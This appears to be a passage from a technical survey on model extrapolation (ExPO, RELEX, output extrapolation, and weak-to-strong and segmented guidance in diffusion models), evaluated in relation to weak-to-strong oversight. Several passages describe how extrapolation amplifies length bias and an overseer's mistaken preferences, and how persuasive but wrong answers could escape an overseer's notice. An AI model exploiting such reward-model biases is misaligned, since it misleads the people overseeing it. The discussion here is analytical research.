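Decoding guidance and its training-time relatives take the change that tuning made in a small model and apply it to a large one. Zheng and colleagues apply more of the change to the model it came from. Their method, ExPO (short for "model extrapolation", though the paper's first title called it weak-to-strong), moves a tuned model's weights further in the direction in which preference tuning has already moved them:

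θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the weights before preference tuning, θ₁ is the weights after it, and α is the size of the extra step. The formula applies to each weight separately. If tuning moved a weight from 1.0 to 1.2, an α of 0.5 adds half of that change, giving 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.3. The result is an ordinary model that needs no further training and takes no more compute to run than the tuned one.

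With γ = 1 + α, the same formula is θ₂ = (1 − γ)θ₀ + γθ₁. In the example, this gives −0.5 × 1.0 + 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.3. The weaker checkpoint has a negative coefficient, so the method moves the parameters away from it. By contrast, training in the 2023 experiment by Burns and colleagues moved the strong student towards the weak supervisor's answers.

### Why a longer step can help

Suppose ω(θ) measures how well a model with weights θ satisfies people's preferences. If tuning changed the weights only slightly, the score along the line from θ₀ through θ₁ is nearly straight:

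ω(θ₀ + γ(θ₁ − θ₀)) ≈ ω(θ₀) + γ ∇ω(θ₀)·(θ₁ − θ₀)

The term after γ is the slope of the line. Setting γ to 1 gives the tuned model, which scores higher than the untuned one, so the slope must be positive. The approximation therefore predicts an even higher score when γ is slightly above 1.

Zheng and colleagues checked both assumptions. In a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, preference tuning had moved the weights only about a twenty-eighth as far as supervised fine-tuning had. They also interpolated between θ₀ and θ₁ for several open models and found that the scores rose with γ. This supports the approximation between the two checkpoints, but ExPO relies on it beyond θ₁.

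A straight-line prediction can still be wrong if the score curves as γ increases. Suppose the score follows 10 + 4γ − γ², so that the untuned model (γ = 0) scores 10 and the tuned model (γ = 1) scores 13. A straight line through those two points predicts 16 at γ = 2, where the true score is 14. At γ = 4 the line predicts 22, but the true score is back to 10, so the extrapolation has cancelled the gain from tuning.

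Similarly, in practice, the best α for a model that had completed 20% of its preference tuning was 2.5, while an α of 4 made the model worse than it was without extrapolation. When α was much too large, models wrote gibberish or failed to stop generating text.

### When the direction is wrong

Even a small extrapolation does harm if tuning has moved the weights in a bad direction. In UltraFeedback, the dataset that Zheng and colleagues used, the preferred replies average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277, so a model can learn to write longer replies instead of better ones. To exaggerate this bias, the researchers put the training pairs with the largest difference in length first.

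After 10% of the training steps, extrapolation raised the reward-model score of the model trained in this order only from 4.62 to 4.69, but it raised the score of a model trained on randomly chosen pairs from 3.59 to 5.82. After 40% of the steps, extrapolation could not improve the length-biased model.

Going through the data twice or doubling the learning rate had a similar effect. Compared with the default settings, either change made the tuned model better but the extrapolated one worse. Models trained this way also wrote longer replies, which suggests they had picked up more of the length bias. So a model that has scored well early in training is not necessarily a good starting point for extrapolation.

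An overseer's mistakes can grow in the same way. If the step is small enough for the log-probabilities of answers to change in proportion to the weights, the extrapolated model satisfies approximately

π₂(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · (π₁(y|x)/π₀(y|x))^γ

At the optimum of preference tuning, this amounts to dividing the penalty β by γ. In the earlier example of the confident wrong answer, tuning with β = 1 raised that answer's share from 10% to about 21%. Extrapolating from there with α = 2.5 would raise it to about 68%. The approximation may fail over a step this large, but the formula amplifies mistaken preferences in the same way as sound ones.

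### What ExPO achieved

In the main experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO and extrapolated from four stages of training. Full training made one pass over the data, so 20% of the steps covered 20% of the data. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for reply length. Before any preference tuning, the model scored 8.7%.

| Share of preference tuning completed | Best α | Win rate without extrapolation | Win rate with extrapolation |
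|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 17.3% | 20.2% |

After extrapolation, the model trained on 20% of the data scored higher than the fully trained one and took about a quarter of the computing time (3 GPU-hours instead of 12, including the search for α). Extrapolation also made up for much of the missing training in the models trained on 10% and 40% of the data, but they stayed slightly below the fully trained model's 17.3%.

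Replies also became much longer. On a separate set of instructions, the 20% model's average reply grew from 294 to 567 tokens in a comparable run. Its win rate without the length correction rose from 8.6% to 22.7%, so most of the gain remained after the correction.

Zheng and colleagues then applied ExPO to twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, which various developers had already tuned. They tried five values of α between 0.1 and 0.5 for each model. Every model's length-corrected win rate rose, by 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points, with a median of about 2. A 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model gained the most, rising from 21.2% to 25.7%. AlpacaEval has only 805 instructions, so the gains of less than a point could be noise, although all twelve scores are very unlikely to have risen by chance.

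Extrapolation can harm other abilities, since it usually amplified the side effects of tuning. In the main experiment, the partially tuned models had improved on misleading questions (TruthfulQA) and declined on school mathematics (GSM8K), and ExPO increased both changes.

The method failed on some pairs of checkpoints. When θ₀ was a base model and θ₁ its supervised fine-tuned version, extrapolation usually brought no improvement and could make the model unusable, probably because fine-tuning changes the weights too much for the approximation. Another model, Storm-7B, broke down at an α of just 0.1. Its developers had put it through three rounds of preference tuning, and Zheng and colleagues suspect it had overfitted to the reward model.

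### Where the judgements came from

ExPO adds no preference data, so the quality of its direction depends on the earlier tuning. In the main experiment, GPT-4 had supplied the preference labels for that tuning. A separate reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, then scored replies to 1,000 instructions to select α, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the final comparison, so none of the judgments came from a weaker model or an unreliable person.

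"Weak" here means less tuned. The checkpoint θ₀ has the same size and pretraining as θ₁, and it doesn't oversee anything. Such a checkpoint can help produce a better model, but this is little evidence about whether a less capable overseer could.

The choice of α also matters because it determines how far the model follows the preferences it has learned. In the length-bias experiment, replies from the biased model averaged 770 tokens after 10% of the steps, compared with 262 for the other model, and the reward model gave the biased model's replies higher scores. The reward model may therefore favour length itself, which would make it a poor guide to when extrapolation has gone too far. A gradual increase in persuasive but wrong answers would also be harder for an overseer to notice than gibberish.

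### Extrapolating reinforcement learning

Answers to math problems can be checked without relying on a judge's taste. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested ExPO on models that learned from a program checking their final answers, in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*. They trained three Qwen models for 500 steps on the MATH competition problems and extrapolated from the first 15% or 20% of training.

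Their own method, RELEX, uses all the early checkpoints, whereas ExPO uses two. For each block of weights, it finds the single direction that accounts for most of the changes so far. It then fits a straight line to how far the weights have moved in that direction and extends the line to predict the weights at a later step. The table shows accuracy on the MATH test. The last column shows the results of extrapolating the model's output instead of its weights.

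| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Full training | ExPO | RELEX | Output extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 67.7% | 71.6% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 82.7% | 85.6% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 85.5% | 87.4% | 81.8% |

ExPO thus reached 79% to 87% of the improvement from full training, including what the early training had achieved before any extrapolation. Wei and colleagues attribute RELEX's advantage to removing noise, since a long step also magnifies the random part of each change in the weights. Extrapolation can also easily go wrong. In their tests, replacing the straight line with a polynomial curve reduced the smallest model's accuracy at the projected step 300 to 0.2%.

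Output extrapolation applies the formula to logits, the scores from which a language model calculates its next-token probabilities. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026), the method takes the logits of an earlier and a later checkpoint and continues the line between them. It averaged 46.7% accuracy on three mathematics tests and one programming test, compared with 44.8% for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. But in the comparison by Wei and colleagues, output extrapolation had the lowest MATH score of the five extrapolation methods on all three models.

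In these experiments, models received rewards for correct answers. The results show that the early part of a training run can predict much of the rest, which would help save computation whatever the source of the reward.

### The same formula in image generation

Weak-to-strong guidance for image-generating flow models computes two velocities at every step and combines them:

v_guided = v_weak + w(v_strong − v_weak)

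At w = 1, the guided velocity equals the strong velocity, and above 1 it goes past the strong velocity. The formula is the same as ExPO's, with w = 1 + α. If the weak velocity is 1.0, the strong one is 1.2 and w is 1.5, the guided velocity is again 1.3.

However, ExPO extrapolates the model's weights once, before generation, whereas guidance leaves the weights unchanged and extrapolates the model's outputs throughout generation. The effects can differ because doubling a change in a network's weights does not generally double the change in its output. The formula also differs slightly from the one for guiding a large flow model with a small tuned pair, where both velocities in the difference come from the small pair.

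| Method | Weaker version | Stronger version | What the formula extrapolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExPO | Model before preference tuning | Model after preference tuning | Weights, once |
| Output extrapolation | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Logits, at every token |
| Classifier-free guidance | Network without the prompt | Same network with the prompt | Velocity, at every step |
| Autoguidance | Smaller or less trained network | Main network | Velocity, at every step |

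Classifier-free guidance is the standard method in image generation. During training, developers leave out the prompt or class label for some examples, so one network learns to work with and without it. During generation, the network computes one velocity without the prompt and another with it, and the software extrapolates from the first past the second. Pictures then match their prompts better and look better, but vary less.

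Classifier-free guidance combines two effects, because the prompt changes both the content and the quality of the network's images. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) separated these effects in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, using a method called autoguidance. Both networks receive the same prompt, but the weak one is smaller, less trained or both.

The proposed explanation is that the two networks make broadly the same errors, but the weak one's are larger. Suppose the correct value is 2.0, the strong network predicts 1.8 and the weak one predicts 1.4. With w = 1.5, the guided value is 1.4 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 2.0, which is correct. If the weak network had instead predicted 2.4, the same rule would give 1.5, which is further from the correct value than the strong network's 1.8.

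Karras and colleagues tested this by damaging a good image model. They measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better). The undamaged model had an FID of 2.56. Randomly switching off 5% of the signals inside the network raised it to 4.98, and switching off 10% raised it to 15.00. Using the more damaged version to guide the less damaged one brought the FID back to 2.55. Even a very bad model can be a useful guide if its faults resemble those of the model it guides.

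### Segmented guidance

*Improving Diffusion Generalization with Weak-to-Strong Segmented Guidance* (2026) describes classifier-free guidance and autoguidance as two ways of producing the weak velocity, and examines when each works best. The researchers calculated the ideal velocity from the training pictures, then measured how much closer each method brought a network to it. Classifier-free guidance helped most early in generation, when the picture is mostly noise and its general content takes shape, while autoguidance helped most near the end, when the details form.

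Segmented guidance therefore starts with the first method and switches to the second. For the Stable Diffusion models, the researchers made the second weak version by skipping three layers of the main network, so they did not have to train another network. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 1,000 captions.

| Guidance | Predicted human preference (HPSv2.1) | Aesthetic score |
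|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 4.98 |
| Classifier-free | 29.2 | 5.28 |
| Layer-skipping | 27.3 | 5.71 |
| Segmented | 29.7 | 5.72 |

Segmented guidance came first in seven of eight comparisons with other methods, across two models, two sets of prompts and both scores. Its lead over the runner-up was often tiny, and most of the benefit comes from using any guidance. Both scores come from models that predict what people like.

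The researchers also built guidance into training, so that the finished network could run without it. Ordinary training teaches a flow model to predict a velocity u, which the software computes from a real picture and the noise added to it. The modified target is

u + w(v_strong − v_weak)

In this version, w = 0 gives ordinary training. Suppose u is 0.5, the network in training predicts 0.6, and its weak version predicts 0.4. With w = 0.5, the target becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6. The segmented version gets the weak velocity by removing the class label at high noise levels and by using an extra output from one of the network's middle layers at low noise levels.

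The table shows results for a network trained on ImageNet pictures. Training times are relative to ordinary training.

| Weak version used in training | Guidance during generation | Training time | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.00 | 31.22 |
| None | Classifier-free | 1.00 | 6.02 |
| Smaller network | None | 1.27 | 13.96 |
| Middle-layer output | None | 1.02 | 16.02 |
| Same network without the label | None | 1.23 | 5.88 |
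| Segmented | None | 1.22 | 4.58 |

A network trained with segmented guidance did better unguided than the ordinary network did with classifier-free guidance, and it needed half as many evaluations per picture. Most of the improvement came from removing the label, since the version that only removed the label reached 5.88. Here a weaker version helps to change the strong model's weights by marking a direction to avoid, while the real pictures supply the correct targets.

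ExPO and segmented guidance in training both produce new weights, but only segmented guidance fully meets condition 1, because ExPO's final step involves no training. Neither meets condition 2, because the supervision came from GPT-4 and a reward model for ExPO and from real pictures for segmented guidance. None of these experiments has a weaker overseer, so they cannot test condition 6.
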